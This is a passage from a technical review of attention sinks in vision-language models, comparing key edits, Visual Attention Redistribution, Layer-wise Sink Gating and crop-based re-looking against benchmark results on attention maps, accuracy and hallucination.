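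The paper describes the sinks' attention as "borrowed" from the text sink because most of that attention went to the text sink after the edit. The alignment of the keys is better evidence for this description than where the attention went. When a token loses its weight, softmax divides that weight among the other tokens in proportion to what they already have. In a head that gives 74% to the text sink, 18% to a visual sink and 8% to everything else, the text sink would receive 90% of the freed attention, regardless of why the visual sink had drawn it.

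### Hiding the brightest tokens instead

A reader without access to the keys could simply hide the most-attended tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* tried this on 100 V\* images by setting every image token above 100 or 10 times the uniform share to zero, without using the boxes. The table shows how often the brightest remaining token was on the object, averaged over the upper half of the layers:

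| Model | Raw map | Tokens above 100× hidden | Tokens above 10× hidden | Keys edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 17% | 10% | 39% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 18% | 28% | 66% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 9% | 3% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22% | 18% | 5% | 17% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 57% | 47% | 5% | 56% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 50% | 5% | 61% |

In the first three models, which are built on Qwen3 and have strong sinks, hiding tokens improved the map less than half as much as the key edit did. In the last three, which lack strong sinks, hiding tokens made the map worse. In InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-2B, most of the tokens with more than 100 times uniform attention were on the object, so the mask removed attention that the map should have shown.

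No attention threshold can separate weak sinks from objects, because both receive similar amounts of attention. A threshold low enough to remove the weak sinks also hides the object.

This comparison changes both how tokens are selected and what happens to them. A useful test would select tokens by their centred cosine but only hide them on the map. Removing one token from a head's softmax doesn't change the ranking of the other tokens in that head, so hiding the right tokens could give much of the same improvement without altering the model.

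### Choosing where to crop

The researchers also tested whether a better map helps a model take a second look at a photograph. In a separate pass over the prompt, they made an attention map with or without the key edit, then found the window with the most attention, using a window one third as wide and one third as tall as the image.

The unedited model then generated its reasoning. When the next-token prediction first became uncertain (entropy above 1 nat, after at least 32 tokens), the method inserted a crop of the window from the original photograph, followed by "Looking at this region again," and let the model continue. Runs with and without the crop used the same random seed, so they were identical until the insertion.

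The benchmarks were V\*, the 4K and 8K versions of HR-Bench, and MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of 1,919 multiple-choice questions about detailed images. Over 28 combinations of model and benchmark, crops from raw maps raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average, and crops from edited maps raised it by 4.1. The table gives each model's average gain over the four benchmarks, along with the share of V\* crops that contained the centre of an object's box:

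| Model | Crops on the object, raw map | Crops on the object, edited map | Gain, raw map | Gain, edited map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22% | 90% | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8% | 89% | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80% | 88% | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 13% | 38% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 82% | 76% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 81% | 81% | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 91% | 91% | 3.1 | 3.1 |

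The edited map's advantage comes from the four models with strong sinks, where editing doubles the average gain from 2.1 to 4.2 points. Qwen3-VL-4B gives the clearest evidence that the crop's location matters. Crops from its raw map, which cover about 11% of the image, contained the object no more often than randomly placed ones might. On average, only crops from the edited map improved this model's results.

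Finding the object more often doesn't always produce many more correct answers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the raw crop missed the object in 78% of cases and the edited crop in 10%, but the gain on V\* rose only from 2.1 to 3.7 points, a difference of three questions out of 191. V\* photographs fit within this model's resolution limit, so a crop adds no new detail. On the 8K photographs, where the first view keeps only about a third of the pixels, the gain rose from 2.0 to 4.4 points.

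Some of the benefit may not depend on the map. Pixtral-12B gained 4.2 points on V\* from raw crops that were on the object only 13% of the time. The gain could be chance, or the model may benefit from an extra image and a prompt to look again. Separating these explanations would require a run that inserts the crop at a random step, which the paper doesn't report, and a run with randomly placed crops.

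### Where the key edit fails

The edit doesn't correct Gemma-4's maps. Averaged over the measured layers, the brightest token was on the object in at most 1% of images before the edit and in none afterwards. In the full-attention layers alone, that share rose from 8–17% to 17–31%. The edit also lowered accuracy on V\* by three points in the 12B and E2B models and changed 15% of the 12B model's answers. The cropping method still uses Gemma-4's raw maps.

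The edit also lowers the accuracy of the smallest models. Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 68% to 61% on V\* and by 13 to 14 points on HR-Bench, and its attention map did not improve. InternVL3.5-2B fell by three points on V\*.

In Qwen3-VL-2B, the edit created a new concentration of attention at layer 2, with nearly 1,000 times the uniform share. According to the paper, shifting a small component along the text sink's direction, û, can turn repulsion into attraction. If a query points away from the text sink (q · û is negative), lowering a key's component along û raises the key's match with the query. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited brought accuracy back to 65%, compared with 66% in a second run of the unedited model.

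The edit also doesn't remove the excess attention to image borders in late layers, and none of the paper's experiments corrects for it. A bright patch at the edge of an edited map should therefore be interpreted with extra caution.

### A cleaner map and the cause of an answer

The key edit raised the share of images whose brightest token was on the object from 0% to 47%, yet Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same answer to 99% of the questions. A map that highlights the right object therefore doesn't prove by itself that the model used that object to answer.

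The match with the box also doesn't show whether the model interpreted the object correctly, since a model can attend to the right sign and misread it. Comparing the edited maps for correct and incorrect answers would show whether the maps help predict mistakes.

An attention map can also be misleading about when information moves. The pruning test on Qwen3-VL-8B suggests that the question tokens may have collected the information they need before the layer the map shows. A bright patch may also contain information from other patches, since image tokens exchange information in the vision encoder and in earlier layers of the language model.

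A claim that the highlighted patches affect the answer needs a direct test. One option is to block the text tokens' attention to those patches at every layer, then compare the effect with that of blocking attention to the same number of other patches. Another is to change the object in the photograph and see whether the answer changes with it.

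## Does redirecting attention away from visual sinks improve answers?

If heads give spare attention to visual sinks, moving it to informative patches might improve the model's answers. Kang and colleagues tested this idea with a method called Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), which raised the scores of all six models they tried. Other researchers later moved attention from visual sinks to the rest of the image in two newer models, and accuracy stayed about the same.

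### Visual Attention Redistribution

VAR needs no training. While the model runs, it changes the attention weights of every text token, in the instructions and in the answer, at every layer except the last:

1. It selects the heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image and whose visual non-sink ratio (the fraction of in-image attention that avoids sinks) reaches a threshold ρ.
2. In those heads, it takes 60% of the weight on every sink, including text sinks.
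3. It spreads this weight over the image tokens that aren't sinks, in proportion to the attention they already receive.

Kang and colleagues call the weight taken from the sinks the attention budget, Ω. For text token i, it is

$$\Omega_i = p \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

Here S is the set of all sinks and p is 0.6. The weight on each sink falls to (1 − p)α, and the weight on each image token j in the non-sink set N becomes

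$$\alpha'_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} + \Omega_i\, \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{m \in N} \alpha_{im}}$$

Ordinary text tokens keep their attention weights, and all the weights together still add up to one. The threshold ρ is 0.8 for general benchmarks, 0.5 for hallucination benchmarks and 0.9 for benchmarks of fine visual detail and spatial relations.

A made-up head with five tokens shows the effect:

| Token | Weight before | Weight after |
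|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| Visual sink | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| Patch showing the object | 0.20 | 0.416 |
| Background patch | 0.10 | 0.208 |
| Word in the question | 0.16 | 0.160 |

The head gives 0.34 of its attention to the image, including 0.30 to ordinary patches. VAR selects it because its non-sink ratio is high, at 0.88 (0.30/0.34). VAR then takes 60% of the 0.54 on the two sinks, or 0.324, and moves it to the ordinary patches. The object patch receives two thirds of this because it already had two thirds of the attention on ordinary patches.

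More than 90% of the budget in this example comes from the text sink. The selection rule makes this outcome more likely, because a head with a non-sink ratio of at least 0.8 gives visual sinks at most 20% of its in-image attention. VAR therefore acts mostly in heads where visual sinks receive little attention, and there it mainly moves attention from the text sink to the image.

The proportional rule multiplies the weight of every non-sink image token by the same factor:

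$$\lambda_i = 1 + \frac{\Omega_i}{\sum_{m \in N} \alpha_{im}}$$

In the example, the factor is 2.08, and the object patch still has twice the weight of the background patch. VAR can make a head attend more strongly to the patches it already favours, but it can't correct a head that favours the wrong ones. *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance* (2026) makes the related argument that methods that boost image attention in proportion to existing weights can amplify visual sinks along with the other patches. VAR avoids this for the sinks it detects. But the sink-dimension score can miss sinks that arise in the encoder, and VAR would then treat them as ordinary patches and give them more attention.

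### Gains on six models

The table shows accuracy without and with VAR on GQA, VizWiz (questions blind people asked about their own photos) and POPE (questions about whether a given object is in the image). The last column shows the average gain across the nine general benchmarks that use a 100-point scale, including GQA and VizWiz.

| Model | GQA | VizWiz | POPE | Mean gain, nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
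| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 53.7 | 84.8 → 85.9 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.3 → 64.9 | 53.6 → 57.2 | 85.5 → 86.6 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B | 64.7 → 65.1 | 57.5 → 58.8 | 85.0 → 87.9 | 0.8 |
| VILA-13B | 63.3 → 63.6 | 60.6 → 64.2 | 83.6 → 85.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.5 → 64.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 0.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63.2 → 63.5 | 63.0 → 65.1 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 1.0 |

Most of the gains were small, but every model improved on all 16 benchmarks in the study, which would be unlikely if VAR had no effect. Qwen2-VL-7B had the smallest average gain, and its GQA score rose by only 0.2 points.

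Kang and colleagues chose VAR's settings using random 10% samples of six of the benchmarks, including POPE, and then reported scores on the full sets. This gives VAR a slight advantage on those six, but it can't explain the gains on GQA or VizWiz, which weren't used to choose the settings.

The results on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination in free-form answers, are hard to interpret. The average score rose from about 2.4 to more than 4 in every model, but the share of answers with hallucinations fell by only 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the score rose from 2.41 to 4.09 while the hallucination rate fell from 44.1% to 43.5%. This mismatch suggests that something other than hallucination affected the grading.

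VAR also gave smaller gains than visual contrastive decoding, a method that runs the model a second time on a distorted image and favours words that depend on the original. On GQA, contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 62.0 to 66.2, and adding VAR brought it to 67.1. VAR needs less compute, though, because it doesn't require a second run.

### Is the attention on sinks surplus?

When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention from visual sinks in every head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, its scores on POPE, MME and MM-Vet (a benchmark of open-ended questions) all fell to zero. Guessing would still get many of POPE's yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero means that the model no longer produced usable answers. This result limits their claim that the attention on sinks is a free resource that the model can put to better use.

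The scaling factor offers an explanation. Redistribution takes the attention that idle heads give to sinks and sends it to ordinary patches with value vectors of normal length. The table compares the head from the example above with an idle head that gives 90% of its attention to the text sink, 5% to a visual sink and 3% to ordinary text:

| | Attention on all sinks | Attention on ordinary patches | After redistribution | Factor |
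|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected head | 54% | 30% | 62% | 2.1 |
| Idle head | 95% | 2% | 59% | 29.5 |

Redirecting an idle head's attention makes it go from adding almost nothing to adding a large amount of unneeded image content. Because every layer has many idle heads, these additions could easily overwhelm the residual stream. Head selection prevents this. When ρ is 0.8, a selected head already gives ordinary patches at least 16% of its attention, so redirection can increase that share by a factor of at most about 4.

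In an idle head, then, attention on a sink keeps the head's output small, as in the softmax explanation of sinks, so it isn't spare capacity. This is consistent with the masking experiment, where blocking text tokens' attention to visual sinks had little effect, because in an idle head most of the freed weight goes to the text sink and the output stays small. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a head can safely redirect the same attention to other patches.

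Redistributing attention can help in the heads that VAR selects, and another experiment supports this selection. Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens' attention to the image in different sets of heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Performance on POPE dropped more when they blocked it in the selected heads than in random heads, and stayed fairly stable when they blocked it only in the unselected heads. The selection also varies from word to word. More heads qualified when the model wrote "Subway", a name it had to read from the image, than when it wrote "in".

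Where the attention goes matters too:

| Tokens that receive the budget | POPE accuracy | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 84.8 | 1,495.5 | 31.1 |
| Image tokens | 85.9 | 1,513.8 | 33.7 |
| Image and text tokens | 85.3 | 1,503.9 | 33.5 |
| Text tokens | 70.0 | 1,497.3 | 26.7 |

Redirecting attention from sinks to text alone lowered the POPE score by 15 points, so taking weight away from sinks doesn't help by itself. The gains come from giving more weight to the image in heads that already attend to it. It is unclear whether any of that weight needs to come from visual sinks. Testing a version of VAR that takes weight only from the text sink would settle this.

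### Moving only the visual sinks' attention

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (October 2026) tested redistributing attention in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. At every layer, the researchers moved the attention on image tokens whose keys align with the text sink's key to the other image tokens, in proportion to their existing attention. One version did this in all heads, and the other only in heads with more than half of their attention on the image.

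Attention to the object in question rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended patch at the layers with strong sinks was again on the object. Yet accuracy stayed flat in both models with either version. Between 89% and 97% of answers did not change, and corrections and new errors among the rest roughly cancelled out. Redistribution changed the output more than the same paper's key edit, which lets the freed attention return to the text sink.

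This is strong evidence that attending more to the right object doesn't automatically produce better answers. It is weaker evidence against VAR, because the two procedures differ in almost every respect:

| | VAR | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four LLaVA-type models, Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B |
| Heads | At least 20% of attention on the image, most of it outside sinks | All heads, or those with over 50% on the image |
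| Sinks that lose attention | Text and visual | Visual only |
| How it finds them | Sink-dimension score | Key alignment with the text sink |
| Share of their attention moved | 60% | All |
| Text tokens affected | Instructions and generated answer | Prompt only |
| Questions | 16 general, hallucination and visual-detail benchmarks | Small objects in V\* photographs |

The most important difference between VAR and the retest is probably which sinks lose attention. The retest only moved weight from some image tokens to others, so the image's total attention stayed the same. VAR takes weight from the text sink, which can more than double the weight on ordinary patches. Its gains could therefore come from the increase in total attention to the image.

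This difference may also explain why redistributing attention in all heads destroyed LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers but did not reduce the newer models' accuracy. In the idle head described above, moving only the visual sink's 5% would raise attention to ordinary patches from 2% to 7%, whereas also moving the text sink's share would raise it to 59%.

The methods also select heads differently. The 50% rule can select heads that attend mainly to visual sinks and barely to the object, whereas VAR excludes them. Redistributing such a head's attention mostly amplifies its weak preferences among ordinary patches.

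V\* is also small, with only 191 questions, so a gain of 1.5 points, which LLaVA-1.5-7B achieved on GQA, would be about three more correct answers. The retest makes large benefits unlikely in these two models, but it could miss a gain of the size VAR usually produced.

Two experiments are needed to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the method. The first is to run VAR with its original head selection on Qwen3-VL-8B, which would show whether the gains carry over to newer models. The second is to redirect only the attention on visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B and test whether this contributed to the original gains.

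### Layer-wise Sink Gating

Choi and colleagues object that VAR always moves attention in one direction. When they swept key-scaling coefficients in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best setting for reasoning tasks gave the larger coefficient to sinks that originate in the encoder in 26 of 32 layers. They therefore trained a small network, Layer-wise Sink Gating (LSG), to choose the coefficients for each question.

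At layer ℓ, the gate g reads the hidden state of the final input token, which can draw on both the image and the whole question. It outputs two numbers, and a softmax turns them into coefficients for the next layer:

$$(\rho_{\text{sink}},\ \rho_{\text{rest}}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(g(h_{\text{last}}^{\ell})\big)$$

As in the sweep, one LSG coefficient scales the keys of encoder-born sinks and the other scales those of all other image tokens, including the language-model-born sinks that VAR targets. Because VAR doesn't target encoder-born sinks, a higher coefficient for them on reasoning tasks doesn't directly contradict VAR.

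The gate has two layers and about 262,000 parameters. Choi and colleagues trained one gate for each of the model's 32 layers in separate runs, using 10,000 examples drawn equally from six types of task. They froze the rest of the model and trained the gates only on next-token prediction, without using the best settings from the sweep.

#### Learned gates against the best fixed setting

The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, for the best gate in each block of four layers. "Best fixed" means the sweep's best setting at that layer for each task category.

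| Layer | MMStar, best fixed | MMStar, learned | CV-Bench, best fixed | CV-Bench, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.2 | +0.3 | +2.8 | +1.7 |
| 7 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +2.7 | +0.5 |
| 10 | +2.1 | +0.7 | +4.0 | +2.1 |
| 13 | +1.1 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| 19 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +0.5 |
| 23 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| 24 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| 30 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

The gate worked best overall at layer 10, where it achieved about a third of the fixed setting's gain on MMStar and about half on CV-Bench. The gain of 0.7 points on MMStar is about 11 more correct answers out of 1,500 questions.

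From layer 19 onwards, the learned gates did better on MMStar than the fixed-setting sweep, which had been treated as an upper bound. The gates can exceed it because they can choose different coefficients for different questions in the same category, while the sweep applies one setting to all of them. The sweep's results are therefore a useful comparison but not a true upper bound.

Choi and colleagues also combined gates from layers 3, 6, 7, 10 and 19, which raised MMStar by 1.6 points and CV-Bench by 3.1. They chose this combination using results on the same two benchmarks, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. On two other benchmarks, the gate at layer 10 raised the score on OCRBench, which tests text reading, from 312 to 314 but lowered MathVista by 0.6 points. The gate at layer 19 raised OCRBench by 3 points and MathVista by 0.1.

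#### Do the gains come from the sinks?

Some of the evidence suggests that the sinks play a role. At layer 10, the gate learned a sink coefficient of about 0.05 for CV-Bench's questions on counting and spatial relations. The other image tokens kept about 95% of their key length, so the gate mainly flattened the logits of the sinks that originate in the encoder. For tasks that need local detail, this resembles the redirection that VAR is designed to produce.

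Within each CV-Bench task, the coefficient hardly varied (standard deviation below 0.01), so it depends on the type of question and very little on the individual image. The gate may be responding to the wording of the task rather than to how much global context a particular image requires.

A more serious problem is that shrinking all the image keys can evidently change scores a great deal, whether or not sinks are involved. Each gate starts with both coefficients at 0.5, which halves all the image keys. The gate at layer 2 stayed close to this setting throughout training, so it changed the balance between sinks and other patches very little. With this gate, accuracy still fell by 16 points on CV-Bench's spatial-relation questions and rose by 10 on MMStar's science and technology questions.

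The choice of tokens also made little difference at layer 10:

| Version at layer 10 | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-born sinks against the rest | +0.7 | +2.1 |
| Language-model-born sinks against the rest | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Three groups | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| LoRA with the same number of parameters | +0.7 | −5.3 |

A possible reason, besides the similar content of the two kinds of sink, is that every version rescales the keys of the whole image. LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training few parameters, matched the gate on MMStar and did much worse on CV-Bench. This comparison doesn't show whether the rescaling is responsible, because LoRA changes the layer's queries, keys, values and outputs for all tokens.

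Rescaling alone can't explain the gain, because gates that used an average over all tokens, or over all image tokens, as input produced no gain. The final token's information about the question seems to matter. To measure how much of the gain depends on the sinks, one could test a gate that still uses the final token as input but applies a single coefficient to all image tokens, or separates a random group of patches from the rest.

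### Hallucination

Researchers have also linked visual sinks to hallucination, meaning statements that the image doesn't support. Plausibly, sinks absorb so much attention that too little is left for informative patches, so the model falls back on what usually appears in similar text. To test this, researchers need to change the sinks and measure whether the rate of hallucination changes.

#### "Dense sinks" in the first layers

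Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, seem at first to find the opposite. Across 5,000 captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B had more "dense vision sink heads" in its first two layers when it generated words that the image supported than when it hallucinated. They concluded that dense sinks protect against hallucination.

Their definition of a sink is much looser than the others in this field. An image token counts as a sink for a given head if the average attention it receives from later tokens exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.0015 in their main example. If the head divided all its attention equally among the 576 image tokens, each would receive 0.0017, so a token can count as a sink with less than an equal share. A head is dense if at least 15% of the image tokens are sinks, which means at least 87, compared with the ten or so visual sinks that Choi and colleagues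 count per layer in the same model.

A dense head therefore attends to many patches at once, so the result is compatible with the work of Kang and colleagues. Both groups want heads to attend more to ordinary patches and less to a few fixed ones, although they use "sink" for nearly opposite patterns.

The caption result is a correlation that text length could produce. Attention to the image can fall as a caption grows, leaving fewer image tokens above the threshold. If false objects also tend to appear late in captions, hallucinated words will coincide with fewer dense heads even if the heads do not help cause them. Comparing true and false object words at the same position in the caption would remove this effect.

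Zhang and colleagues then tested an intervention that finds the head with the most sinks in an early layer and copies its attention map to all the other heads in that layer. They report that this reduces hallucination in several models. The result shows that early attention can affect hallucination, but the intervention replaces the attention of up to 31 heads, including their attention to text. Copying a randomly chosen head instead would show whether the improvement depends on the density of the copied pattern.

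#### A second run of VAR on hallucination benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also ran VAR themselves on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two of their measures come from CHAIR, which compares the objects named in a caption with those in the photograph. Recall is the share of the photograph's objects that the caption names.

| Measure | Original result | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy | 84.8% → 85.9% | 84.0% → 86.5% |
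| Captions that name an absent object | 45.0% → 43.2% | 51.0% → 52.4% |
| Named objects that are absent | 14.7% → 13.8% | 15.2% → 14.5% |
| Recall | – | 75.2% → 79.1% |

The second run reproduced the gain on POPE but not the drop in the share of captions with an error. This may be because recall was higher with VAR. The captions named more of the objects that were present, which gave them more chances to include at least one mistake, even if a smaller proportion of the named objects were wrong. The baseline used beam search, which considers several candidate captions at once. If the VAR run generated text differently, that could also explain part of the change.

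VAR is an intervention, so these results are better causal evidence than a comparison of attention maps. They suggest that giving more attention to ordinary patches in selected heads can make a model somewhat more accurate about which objects are present. But they don't show that visual sinks caused the original errors, because much of the extra attention may come from the text sink.

#### Re-sinking during training

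Kan and colleagues (2026), in *RAR*, trace the problem to training. They observe that a multimodal model's intermediate layers often perform better than its final ones, and attribute this to "re-sinking", in which attention heads turn into sink heads that attend mostly to uninformative background. They argue that text dominates the training signal, so only sparse gradients reach the attention weights. In their account, the resulting heads give the image too little attention and bias the output towards what the text alone would suggest.

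This fits the pattern in the Qwen3-based models, whose visual sinks strengthen in the second half of the network. But the stronger late sinks and the weaker final layers could also be separate results of the same training. Late layers prepare the next word and may require little information from the image.

Interventions at test time provide limited evidence against re-sinking as a cause of errors. The key edit removed the late sinks in four models and hardly changed their answers, but it also gave the image no extra attention. The redistribution test in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* increased attention to the object at those layers, and accuracy still didn't improve. However, neither intervention can undo what a head learned in training. A head that learned to attend to a sink may be unable to process an object usefully, even when an intervention makes it attend to one.

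Changing the training is therefore a better test. Kan and colleagues report that their framework improves results on 20 benchmarks, including tests of hallucination, and outperforms ordinary supervised fine-tuning while making the model 10.3% faster. These gains support the method, but higher scores alone don't show that re-sinking is the cause. Showing that would require preventing sink heads from forming while keeping the rest of the training the same, and checking whether the final layers improve and the model hallucinates less often.
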